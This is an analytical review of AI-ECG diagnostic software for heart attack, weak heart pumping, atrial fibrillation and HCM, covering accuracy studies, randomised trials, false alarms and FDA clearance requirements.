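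*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (Nani, Donazzan and Engl, 2026) reports results for a commercial smartphone system, which the abstract does not name. The study enrolled 1,490 people at a hospital in Bolzano, Italy, who had suspected heart attacks but no ST elevation, the classic ECG pattern. The results were presented at a European Society of Cardiology (2026) congress in March. The system flagged 108 people, 91 of whom had OMI, and missed another 27 people with OMI, giving a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 84%. The abstract also states that the system identified "84% of OMI cases", but 84% is the PPV; the system identified 77% of the cases.

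The study was prospective, which is a strength, but its comparison with ordinary care is misleading. The abstract gives ordinary care a PPV of 42% because 118 of the 283 patients who had an angiogram had OMI. Guidelines recommend angiography for many heart attacks in which the artery is only partly blocked, so most of the other 165 angiograms were probably not mistakes. The abstract gives no separate accuracy for the clinicians' ECG readings, even though it concludes that the AI outperformed them. Another 1,207 patients had no angiogram because their troponin was normal or stable. The study could have missed blockages in some of them, though probably not many.

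The least favourable result comes from Porto. In *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, Alves, Viana and colleagues (2026) tested Powerful Medical's OMI network on 812 people admitted with heart attacks. The network was no better than experienced cardiologists reading the same ECGs and only slightly better than the STEMI criteria. Sensitivity and specificity were 58.9% and 85.7% for the network, 59.8% and 90.2% for the cardiologists, and 54.2% and 81.2% for the STEMI criteria.

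The definition of OMI may be part of the explanation. Alves and colleagues counted 84% of the heart attacks as OMI, compared with 29% in Sweden. Some of that difference is expected because Swedish ambulances take obvious cases straight to the heart unit, but a broad definition could also include arteries that had partly reopened, which are harder to detect. In the registry of 2,523 activations, sensitivity was 96.3% when little or no blood was passing through the artery and 86.9% when flow was normal by the time of the angiogram. However, a broad definition would lower the cardiologists' sensitivity too, so it doesn't explain why the network failed to beat them.

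| Study | Patients | True cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registry | 1,032 activations | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 304 activations | 61% | 89% | 73% |
| Alves and colleagues | 812 heart attacks | 84% | 59% | 86% |
| Nani and colleagues | 1,490 suspected heart attacks, no ST elevation | 8% | 77% | 99% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 people with chest pain | 2% | 52% | 99% |

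The Italian and Portuguese abstracts list no authors from Powerful Medical and name no funder. Public and charitable grants paid for the Swedish study, but three of its authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, which also ran the network without seeing the diagnoses. The Swedish result is most useful to an emergency department that wants to run the network on everyone with chest pain, while the US registry is more relevant to a cardiologist who wants a second opinion on an activation.

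Two other results come from summaries on Powerful Medical's website. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain* (2025) covers more than 4,000 consecutive German patients. The AI found 73 of 104 blocked arteries (70%), while the STEMI criteria found 30. *AI-enhanced electrocardiogram for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (2026) reports less favorable results. In high-risk patients without ST elevation, specificity was 78%, and the first ECG alone was not sensitive enough to rule out a blockage. Repeating the ECG helped, plausibly because an artery can close, or the signs can appear, after the first recording.

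### What a false alarm or a miss means

Lindow and colleagues counted 237 of the 480 people flagged by the network as false alarms. Of those 237, 133 were having a heart attack without a fully blocked artery, and only 104 had no heart attack at all. The count therefore makes the network look worse than it would to an emergency doctor, because a doctor who responds to an alert that is wrong about the blockage may still find a patient who needs urgent care.

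Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would have increased the number of blocked arteries the network found from 243 to 300 of 467, but it would also have increased false alarms from 237 to 818. That is about ten more false alarms for each extra case found, and the network would still have missed more than a third of the blockages. A negative result therefore can't rule out OMI in someone whose symptoms suggest it. The negative predictive value was 99% largely because 98% of these patients had no OMI.

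The network's advantage also depends on what it replaces. The ordinary STEMI criteria found 23% of cases, and a rule-based program from Glasgow found 32%. When Lindow and colleagues extended the written criteria to cover more leads and patients with conduction problems or thickened heart muscle, sensitivity rose to 41%, but the PPV was only 14%. The researchers applied all these rules by computer and no doctor read the ECGs, so the study does not show whether the network would outperform the doctors on duty.

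Only 21 of the 243 patients with OMI whom the network flagged had an angiogram within 90 minutes. This suggests that others could have had one sooner, but the doctors never saw the network's output, and some patients may have had good reasons to wait. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* similarly describes the US registry's gains as modelled rather than observed. Randomised trials such as DIFOCCULT-3 are needed to test whether the alerts change treatment.

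### Doctors against the network

Shroyer and colleagues compared doctors with the AI system Queen of Hearts in a study reviewed by the SGEM (2026), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research. The 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists each read 18 difficult ECGs and decided whether to activate the catheterisation laboratory. Both groups were correct in about 66% of cases, compared with 89% for Queen of Hearts. Several of the researchers owned shares in or consulted for Powerful Medical, the company that makes Queen of Hearts.

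The network's 89% means 16 correct answers out of 18. The study's confidence interval of 82% to 93% is far too narrow for so few ECGs; a standard calculation gives roughly 67% to 97%. The network probably did better than the average doctor on this set, but replacing two or three of the ECGs could have changed the gap considerably.

The doctors' score shows how hard these 18 ECGs are to read in isolation, but it is weak evidence of how many heart attacks they miss at work. The SGEM's guest, the emergency physician Amal Mattu, doubted the result because he thought doctors who missed 35% of blocked arteries would soon lose their jobs. But the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous ECGs, half of them from patients with OMI, and the doctors read them in an online survey, without the repeat ECGs, blood tests and bedside ultrasound they would normally use.

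### Hidden structural disease

The comparison in which EchoNext scored 77% and cardiologists 64% has a similar weakness. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes these figures as accuracy and notes that the 13 cardiologists had only the ECGs, without patient histories or examination findings. In a clinic, a cardiologist could also listen for a heart murmur, often the first sign of valve disease.

Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* describes the same result as identifying "77% of structural heart problems". That would be a sensitivity, which is different from accuracy. If half of the ECGs came from people with disease, a system with 77% accuracy could detect 90% of those people and give false alarms in 36% of healthy people, or detect 64% and give false alarms in 10%. A hospital needs to know both rates to estimate how many extra ultrasound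 scans it would have to pay for and how many people with disease the system would miss.

Columbia also reports high accuracy across four hospital systems. In this kind of validation, researchers can often check only patients who had an ultrasound scan, and doctors order scans mostly for people they already suspect of having heart disease. The heart-attack registry has the same selection problem. A prospective study can avoid it by scanning people regardless of their score, including many with low scores, so that researchers can estimate how much disease the system missed.

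### When clinicians see the AI's answer

The cardiologists did half of their reviews with EchoNext's help, and their accuracy on these was 69%, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. The AI improved their readings, but they would have scored about 77% if they had accepted its answer every time, so they must have been wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

An average like this can hide over-reliance on the AI. Suppose a doctor reads 100 ECGs and the AI's help raises correct answers from 64 to 69. The AI may have corrected five mistakes and caused none, or it may have corrected 15 and caused 10. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report results separately for ECGs the AI read correctly and those it misread.

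Studies of older software have the same limitation. In *Impact of computer-interpreted ECGs* (2023), healthcare professionals read 60 ECGs in two phases so that researchers could compare their readings with and without a computer report. Accuracy improved by up to 19.9%, according to GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*. GE sells such software, and "up to" means this was the best of several results.

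A Swedish study of primary care provides better evidence of harm. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in whom rule-based software had reported one of these two rhythms. The software was wrong in 89 of them, and the doctors failed to correct it in 36 of those cases. Twelve of these patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need, which can cause serious bleeding. Some of the doctors might have made the same mistake without the software, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

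The software's PPV in that study was 91%, so a doctor who accepted every positive reading would usually have been right. A more accurate AI-ECG system could make this problem worse, because doctors who rarely see it make a mistake may stop checking. A careful doctor can check a reading of atrial fibrillation against the trace, but often can't see the signs the AI uses to detect structural heart disease, so only an ultrasound scan can show that it was wrong. A false positive will usually lead to a scan and be corrected, but a false negative may go unnoticed until the patient develops symptoms.

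## Do patients fare better when clinicians use them?

A correct alert helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it, usually by ordering another test. The test must then confirm the disease, and the patient must receive a treatment that works. Accuracy studies measure whether the alert is correct but not whether any of these later steps happen.

Suppose 100 people have undiagnosed weak heart pumping. The network flags 80 of them, doctors order an ultrasound scan for 40 of those, and 36 start treatment. If treatment saves the life of one in 20 people treated, it saves about 1.8 lives. Raising the network's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase this to about 2.0. Keeping sensitivity at 80% but scanning everyone the network flags would double the 1.8 to 3.6.

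Some of these people would have been diagnosed anyway, perhaps because they already had symptoms. To find out how many, researchers need a comparison group without alerts, and random assignment is the best way to make the two groups alike. Most trials of AI-ECG systems have measured changes in care, such as new diagnoses or shorter delays. There is far less evidence on whether patients live longer or have fewer strokes.

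### More diagnoses of weak pumping

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the best-known example, a trial in American primary care called EAGLE. The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams either to see a neural network's results or to work as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Its endpoint was a new diagnosis, within 90 days, of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, meaning that the left ventricle pumps out no more than half of its blood with each beat. Doctors who saw the results made this diagnosis in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in the other group, a difference of about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients.

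The network flagged 6% of patients. When doctors saw the alert, 49.6% of these patients had a scan and 19.5% received a new diagnosis, compared with 38.1% and 14.5% when doctors did not see it. That is only 2.3 extra scans for each extra diagnosis. Even with the alert, about half of the flagged patients had no scan.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 patients of non-cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in the alert group had a new diagnosis, compared with 1.1% in the other group. The table covers only patients the network flagged.

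| Flagged patients | Doctor saw alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 629 | 583 |
| Had a scan | 231 | 248 |
| Ejection fraction 50% or less | 79 | 50 |
| of these, 31–50% | 64 | 33 |
| of these, 30% or less | 15 | 17 |

With alerts, doctors scanned fewer flagged patients but found more disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts led to more cardiology consultations (29.3% against 23.5%), which helped doctors choose better whom to scan. Consultations can't be the whole explanation, because the share of scans that found disease was also higher with alerts among flagged patients who had no consultation (32% against 18%).

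The extra diagnoses were all of milder disease. This matters because the trial was originally registered with a different endpoint, an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, and a planned enrollment of 84,000 patients. The researchers updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the trial's last ECGs. The published counts don't show the result for the original endpoint, but diagnoses at 30% or below did not increase. Deaths within 30 days were also similar (4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without), though a month is too short to see much benefit from treating a weak heart.

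Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with a Nigerian trial of women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. They estimate one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in the summary table, where one reason for the low rating is that doctors knew which group their patients were in.

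The low rating seems more reasonable, particularly for the Nigerian trial. It found weak heart pumping in 4.1% of the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. But the protocol required an ultrasound scan for every woman in the AI group, so the scans alone could explain the difference.

A much larger British trial, TRICORDER, found no benefit (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*). It randomly assigned 205 primary care practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Those in the AI group received stethoscopes that record heart sounds and a 15-second single-lead ECG, and software checks both for weak pumping, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart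 failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Clinicians rarely used the stethoscopes. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, or fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Even a perfect device could hardly have changed the overall diagnosis rate with so little use. Kelshiker and colleagues found higher detection rates where clinicians used the stethoscope, but they may have used it mostly on people they already suspected of having heart disease. In EAGLE, the software ran on ECGs that patients were having anyway, so clinicians didn't need to use a new device.

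Several ongoing trials also focus on diagnosis. For example, HEART-AI will measure how many cases of structural heart disease doctors find and how soon patients have an ultrasound scan, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

### Atrial fibrillation and stroke

Atrial fibrillation can cause blood clots that lead to a stroke, and blood-thinning drugs reduce this risk. The BEAGLE study tested whether a network could use ECGs with a normal rhythm to choose people for longer monitoring. Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*. Researchers offered 1,003 older people with a raised risk of stroke up to 30 days of monitoring with a patch. The patches detected atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of those the network classified as high-risk and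 1.6% of those it classified as low-risk.

The researchers compared BEAGLE participants with similar patients in ordinary care, rather than randomising them. After about ten months, 10.6% of the high-risk participants had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, compared with 3.6% of their matches. Among low-risk people the figures were 2.6% and 1.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, though that difference may be due to chance. Much of the increase in diagnoses probably came from the monitoring itself, which the network directed to the people most likely to benefit. The study did not measure strokes or deaths, and Pantelidis and colleagues add that the value of treating atrial fibrillation found only by long monitoring is still debatable.

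A more recent trial tested whether alerts about atrial fibrillation already visible on the ECG change treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 233 non-cardiologists at two Taiwanese hospitals to receive alerts or not. The network found atrial fibrillation in 520 of their patients who were at risk of stroke and had no earlier diagnosis of the condition. Within 90 days of discharge, 23.3% of these patients in the alert group had a prescription for a modern blood thinner, compared with 12.0% in the other group.

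The alerts nearly doubled prescribing, but more than three quarters of the patients in the alert group still received no such drug. Some may have had a good reason not to take one, such as a high risk of bleeding. The trial found no difference in strokes or deaths, but it was far too small to rule one out. The alerts led to about 31 extra prescriptions. If 4% of untreated patients had a stroke each year and the drugs prevented two thirds of these, the extra prescriptions would prevent less than one stroke a year. Bleeding was not among the trial's listed endpoints.

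### Faster treatment of heart attacks

ARISE, a Taiwanese trial published in 2024, tested alerts for STEMI. Its endpoint was the time from a patient's arrival at hospital until a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon. The median was 82 minutes when the network alerted the cardiologist on duty, compared with 96 minutes under usual care. The trial included 43,234 patients, but this comparison includes only the 132 who had a STEMI in the emergency department, 67 of them in the alert group. Faster treatment is associated with lower mortality, so the 14-minute reduction is encouraging, but it does not prove that more patients survived.

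ARISE also provides no evidence about blocked arteries without the STEMI pattern. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) lists STEMI alerts and screening for weak pumping among the best-tested uses of AI-ECG, but describes detection of occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) as mainly at the validation stage.

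DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish trial of 6,007 people with suspected heart attacks, includes patients without the STEMI pattern, but it tests a whole diagnostic approach of which AI is only one part. According to *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (2026), the trial assigned the cardiologists who reopen arteries to one of two approaches, and patients received the approach of the team on duty. Doctors following one approach used the conventional STEMI criteria, while those following the other actively looked for a blocked artery using their own judgement, AI-assisted ECG reading and bedside ultrasound.

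Powerful Medical's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI (DIFOCCULT-3)* (2024) describes the trial as an evaluation of AI-assisted ECG interpretation, which gives the AI too much prominence. The new approach also involves ultrasound and greater attention by doctors to blocked arteries, so if patients do better, the trial can't show how much of the improvement is due to the AI.

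The primary endpoint is death or hospital readmission for any cause within a year. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* gives October 2025 as the expected end of recruitment, so the last patient's one-year follow-up would end in October 2026. As of early December 2026, only secondary findings had appeared.

These secondary findings cover the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The new approach identified 63.7% of the blocked arteries, while the guidelines' criteria for high-risk patients identified 7.1%, but its specificity was lower (79.9% versus 96.4%). The exact figures may be unreliable because several percentages don't match the published counts (98 of 1,287 is 7.6%, for example). An arithmetic error is unlikely to explain such a large gap in detection, but better detection doesn't show that patients lived longer.

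A smaller trial in Lugano, Switzerland, randomises access to the AI itself. NCT07077057 aims to enrol 500 people with a suspected heart attack but no clear STEMI, and gives clinicians the output of Powerful Medical's PMcardio software for half of them. Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, lists four outcomes that together form the primary endpoint, in order of importance:

1. death from heart disease or stroke within 30 days
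2. the start of a procedure on a blocked artery within 120 minutes
3. the time before that procedure
4. the peak level of troponin, which reflects how much heart muscle has died

The analysis compares every patient in the AI group with every patient in the other group. If one died and the other survived, the survivor's group wins. If they tie on death, they are compared on the next outcome, and so on. The result is the number of wins divided by the number of losses. Deaths within 30 days should be fairly rare, and if 8% of the participants have OMI, as in the Bolzano study, only about 40 people will have a blocked artery to treat. Troponin could therefore decide most comparisons. A positive overall result would need to be reported with separate results for each outcome, or readers might mistake lower troponin for fewer deaths. The trial's primary follow-up is expected to finish in August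 2027.

### The trial that found fewer deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence so far of a benefit to health. The trial randomised 15,965 patients in emergency departments and on hospital wards in Taiwan. A neural network used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death, and in the alert group it warned the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small.

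Almost all of the benefit was among patients the network classed as high-risk. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reports seven fewer deaths per 100 of these patients. Deaths from heart disease in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about a third of that reduction. The network flagged roughly one patient in ten, so 0.2% is one or two deaths, and the size of the effect on cardiac deaths is very uncertain.

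Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. Flagged patients received more intensive care if their doctors saw the alert. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist not involved in the trial, suggested in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the benefit may come more from closer attention and extra tests than from the AI's predictions.

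Extra attention would still be a benefit of the alerts, as long as it goes to the right patients. But a simpler alert might identify those patients equally well. The network's risk score was correlated with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score that hospitals can calculate without an ECG. A trial comparing AI alerts with alerts based on the early-warning score would show whether the network adds any benefit.

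The result also needs to be replicated elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. Thirteen of the trial's authors may profit from use of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

### False alarms, missed cases and unreadable ECGs

An unnecessary ultrasound scan does no physical harm, but it costs money, worries the patient and takes a place someone else may need. In EAGLE's alert group, about 39% of the flagged patients who had a scan received a new diagnosis. (Ahmed and colleagues give the PPV as 19.5%, but that figure includes flagged patients who never had a scan.) In outpatient studies of more severe weakness, PPV was 4.9% to 6.9%, or 14 to 20 scans for each case found. In another study, doctors followed up 217 people whom a network had flagged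 for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and only 7.8% had it.

Some false positives may be early warnings. In one study, people with a positive result but a normal scan were five times as likely to develop weak pumping over the next five years. That might justify another scan later, but it doesn't show that treating these people early would help.

False alarms can also lead doctors to ignore the system. Doctors override 49% to 96% of clinical alerts, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*. The same review suggests that cardiologists in ARISE responded even late at night because the alerts were usually right. The alerts' positive predictive value was 89.5%, compared with 12.9% for an older automated system.

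A negative result can also be wrong. In EAGLE's alert group, about 110 of about 240 new diagnoses were in patients the network had not flagged. In the Taiwanese trial by Tsai and colleagues, 25 of 104 were. The true number of missed cases is unknown, because only 14% of the unflagged patients in the Taiwanese trial had a scan. Doctors in that trial scanned the same share of unflagged patients in both groups, so there was no sign that reassuring results led them to cancel planned scans.

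The trial evidence doesn't show how often a hospital should expect unreadable ECGs. Tsai and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist that covers the handling of poor-quality input, but their paper gives no count of unreadable recordings. Nor do the abstracts of EAGLE, TRICORDER, DIFOCCULT-3 and the Taiwanese trials of mortality and atrial fibrillation alerts, or the reviews' accounts of ARISE and BEAGLE.

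### Do low-risk tools need trials before use?

Hospitals can already buy some of these systems without waiting for evidence on deaths or strokes. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 per AI-ECG assessment in 2026, according to *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026). At one extra diagnosis per 204 people screened, that is about $28,000 per extra diagnosis, excluding the cost of any scans.

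People who would allow early use can point out that the patient is having an ECG anyway and that a positive result leads only to a safe scan. Doctors also have good treatments for weak pumping, so it seems reasonable to expect that finding it earlier will help. Developers update their software often, so a five-year trial may test a version nobody uses any more.

A trial large enough to detect a reduction in deaths may also be impossible. Suppose one in 204 people screened gets an extra diagnosis, and treatment saves one in 20 of those diagnosed. Screening would then save one life for every 4,080 people screened. If about 4% of participants died during the trial, a trial would need about ten million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising only flagged patients would make the trial smaller, but with five extra diagnoses for every 100 of them, as in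 EAGLE, and a death rate of 10%, each group would still need about 230,000 people.

People who want trials first can reply that the expected benefit depends on who gets the extra diagnoses. The classic trial of the heart drug enalapril in people without symptoms enrolled patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. Most of the extra patients diagnosed in the Taiwanese hospital had ejection fractions between 31% and 50%, so many of them may gain less from treatment. One analysis of EAGLE estimated a cost of $27,858 for each additional year of life in good health, but EAGLE was not designed to measure health, so the estimate relies on assumptions about the benefit of earlier treatment. Shaulian and colleagues want evidence of better outcomes before AI-ECG systems are used more widely. TRICORDER also gives reason not to assume that an approved tool will lead to more diagnoses.

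A mortality trial seems excessive for a tool that only prompts a safe scan for a treatable disease. A randomised trial that counts confirmed diagnoses by severity is a fairer requirement, and it need not delay use by much. A hospital can show alerts for a random half of its patients while it introduces the system, much as Tsai and colleagues did using medical record numbers. If an alert could lead clinicians to start a risky drug, or a negative result could lead them to cancel an urgent procedure, mistakes can cause serious harm, so a trial should measure bleeding, delayed treatment and deaths.

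## What evidence does the US regulator require?

Before companies sell software that flags possible heart disease on an ECG, the FDA asks them for evidence that it is accurate, including on ECGs from at least three sites that provided no training data. This evidence can come from stored recordings, and companies do not have to prove that the software helps patients live longer.

### Which software needs authorisation

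Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA, where they both work, applies the exemption. The software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not process or analyse a medical image or a signal from the body.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
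- It gives a clinician recommendations but does not direct the decision.
- It lets the clinician check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

An AI-ECG system analyses a signal from the body, so it does not qualify for exemption. A program can need authorisation even if it does not process the ECG trace itself. In one of the FDA's examples, a program combines the ST elevation from a written ECG report with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA regulates this program because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules on a program that estimates someone's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The FDA reasons that people rely too much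 on a computer's advice when they have little time to check it.

### De Novo and 510(k)

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III, the highest, which normally requires the strictest kind of approval. If the risks are moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new device type in a lower class and usually attaches special controls, which are requirements that every device of that type must meet. A company can make this request after the FDA rejects a 510(k) application, or directly if it finds no equivalent device (Federal Register order, 2025).

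Later companies can use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

A device can count as equivalent to a predicate that uses quite different recordings. Tempus ECG-PH, which the FDA cleared in August 2026, analyses ordinary hospital ECGs for signs of pulmonary hypertension. Its predicate, the CorVista System, uses its own seven-channel lead set and an optical pulse sensor. Such comparisons can also form very long chains. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*, reports that 51 later clearances trace back to software from one company, Monebo, which received another clearance in October 2026.

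Special controls can require a company seeking 510(k) clearance to provide test data for each new product. Clearance would be poor evidence of accuracy if the company only had to show that its product resembled an earlier one.

### Rhythm software and disease alerts

Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* counts 97 cleared AI devices in cardiology, 48 of which analyse ECGs. The ECG devices that identify rhythms and other visible abnormalities usually reach the market through older device categories, as successors to rule-based programs.

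Software that looks for hidden disease comes under a newer regulation, 21 CFR 870.2380. It covers "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", which suggests that a patient may have a particular heart condition and needs further tests. The regulation explicitly excludes software intended to detect arrhythmias, so a hospital can't assume that the maker of an atrial fibrillation detector had to meet the requirements described below, even if the detector is a neural network. The distinction makes some sense because a cardiologist can check a reported rhythm against the trace.

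The FDA created this device type for Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an often inherited thickening of the heart muscle. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the classification has applied since 3 August 2023. The formal order followed three years later, listed in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) on 10 September 2026 and effective the next day. In the meantime, other companies used the 510(k) route to bring similar products to market. RegDataLab's *QYE* lists 2025 clearances for software from Bunkerhill Health and Anumana that detects weak pumping. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253801* (2026) records another for Anumana in April 2026, for cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart.

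### The special controls

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls for this device type. They cover five areas:

- **Test data.** The company must use real-world data from representative patients, independent of the training data. The data must cover the range of sources and recording quality that the software is likely to meet. They must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that the company did not use for training, with enough cases in important groups, including groups defined by equipment.
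- **Results.** The company must report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and PPV, with separate analyses for each site, relevant demographic group and type of recording system. It must justify its performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up tests, and show that the output is consistent over the full range of inputs.
- **Software.** The company must describe how recording hardware is likely to affect performance, how the software checks the quality of its input, and what protects the result if a user makes a mistake or a component fails.
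- **Human factors.** The company must study whether the intended users could misinterpret the output.
- **Labelling.** The label must list the hardware tested, the results, the groups in which the software may do less well, and recording problems that can affect it. It must also warn users not to take the absence of an alert as proof that the patient needs no follow-up.

These controls address many of the weaknesses of benchmark studies. A company can't satisfy them with one public dataset from one make of machine, and it has to consider poor-quality recordings.

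But the controls contain few numbers. They set no minimum sensitivity or maximum share of unreadable ECGs, and they don't name a noise test. They also don't define "geographically diverse" or require the company to follow new patients. Much depends on what the FDA accepts in practice.

### Viz HCM

Viz.ai developed its network with 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 people in the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil. It then tested the network on 3,196 stored ECGs from three hospitals, 291 of them from people with HCM. The software flagged 199 of the 291, for a sensitivity of 68.4%. It also flagged 25 of the 2,905 ECGs from people without the disease, for a specificity of 99.1%.

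In Viz HCM's test set, 199 of the 224 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 89%. That PPV would not apply in a hospital, because 9% of the test ECGs came from people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), while the FDA's calculation assumes that 0.2% of patients have it. At that prevalence, the PPV is 13.7%. Among 100,000 patients, Viz HCM would flag about 1,000, of whom 137 would have the disease, and would miss 63 others who have it.

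The results by hospital are less reassuring than the overall figures:

| Hospital | Flagged, of those with HCM | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 82 of 111 | 73.9% | 98.9% | 0.982 |
| Massachusetts General, Boston | 75 of 107 | 70.1% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Salem | 42 of 73 | 57.5% | 99.0% | 0.948 |

The software missed 43% of cases in Salem, despite a high AUROC of 0.948. If sensitivity were the same at every site, a spread at least this wide would occur about 6% of the time, so chance could explain it. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the PPV would be 26% at Massachusetts General and 10% in Salem. These PPVs are very rough because they are based on only 4 and 10 false alarms.

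The FDA accepted these three sites as geographically diverse, although all are in Massachusetts and Salem is only about 25 kilometres from Boston. They include both academic and community hospitals, which may matter more than distance, but the test could not reveal a problem that occurs only in another part of the country.

Viz HCM was also less sensitive in women (61.2%) than in men (75.0%), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its AUROC was slightly higher for women (0.979 against 0.971), so women's scores were probably lower overall and fewer of them reached the threshold. A lower threshold for women might close much of the gap but cause some extra false alarms.

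Other groups were too small to support any conclusion. The software flagged all seven Hispanic patients with HCM, and the FDA document gives a confidence interval of 59.6% to 105.0% for this sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the method used to calculate the interval was unsuitable for so few people. The document also lists an analysis by make and model of ECG machine but gives no results for it.

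#### What the test left out

Reviewers excluded any ECG with a corrupt lead, but the FDA does not report how many they removed. The exclusion seems to conflict with the requirement for data that cover the range of quality found in use. It may be defensible if the software rejects such ECGs, but anyone estimating how many patients the software would find would then need the number. If 5% of people with HCM had a corrupt lead and received no result, the share of cases found would fall from 68.4% to 65%.

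The reference standard has weaknesses too. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any available imaging, and a second checked only 60 cases. The FDA writes that the reviewers confirmed HCM using the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which are normally based on the height of ECG waves. If the reviewers used them that way, patients with obviously abnormal ECGs were more likely to count as cases, which would make the software look more sensitive.

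People could be classed as not having HCM simply because their charts didn't mention it. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about six of the 2,905 people in this group might have had undiagnosed disease. A correct alert for any of them would count as a false alarm, which would understate the software's performance. If it had flagged all six, the PPV in use would be about 17% instead of 13.7%.

A bigger concern is that doctors had already diagnosed the 291 cases. Viz HCM is meant to find people whose disease doctors have missed, and these people may have milder disease and more normal ECGs. Its sensitivity in this group could be well below 68.4%.

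#### Why the FDA said yes

The FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks because HCM is hard to diagnose and a false alarm usually leads only to routine follow-up tests. That is a reasonable argument for accepting a PPV of 13.7%, but the FDA's argument about missed cases is less convincing. It writes that specificity is high enough "to address the risk of false negatives", but specificity measures false alarms, and the software missed 92 patients with HCM. The real protection against missed cases is the label's warning that a result without an alert does not rule out the disease.

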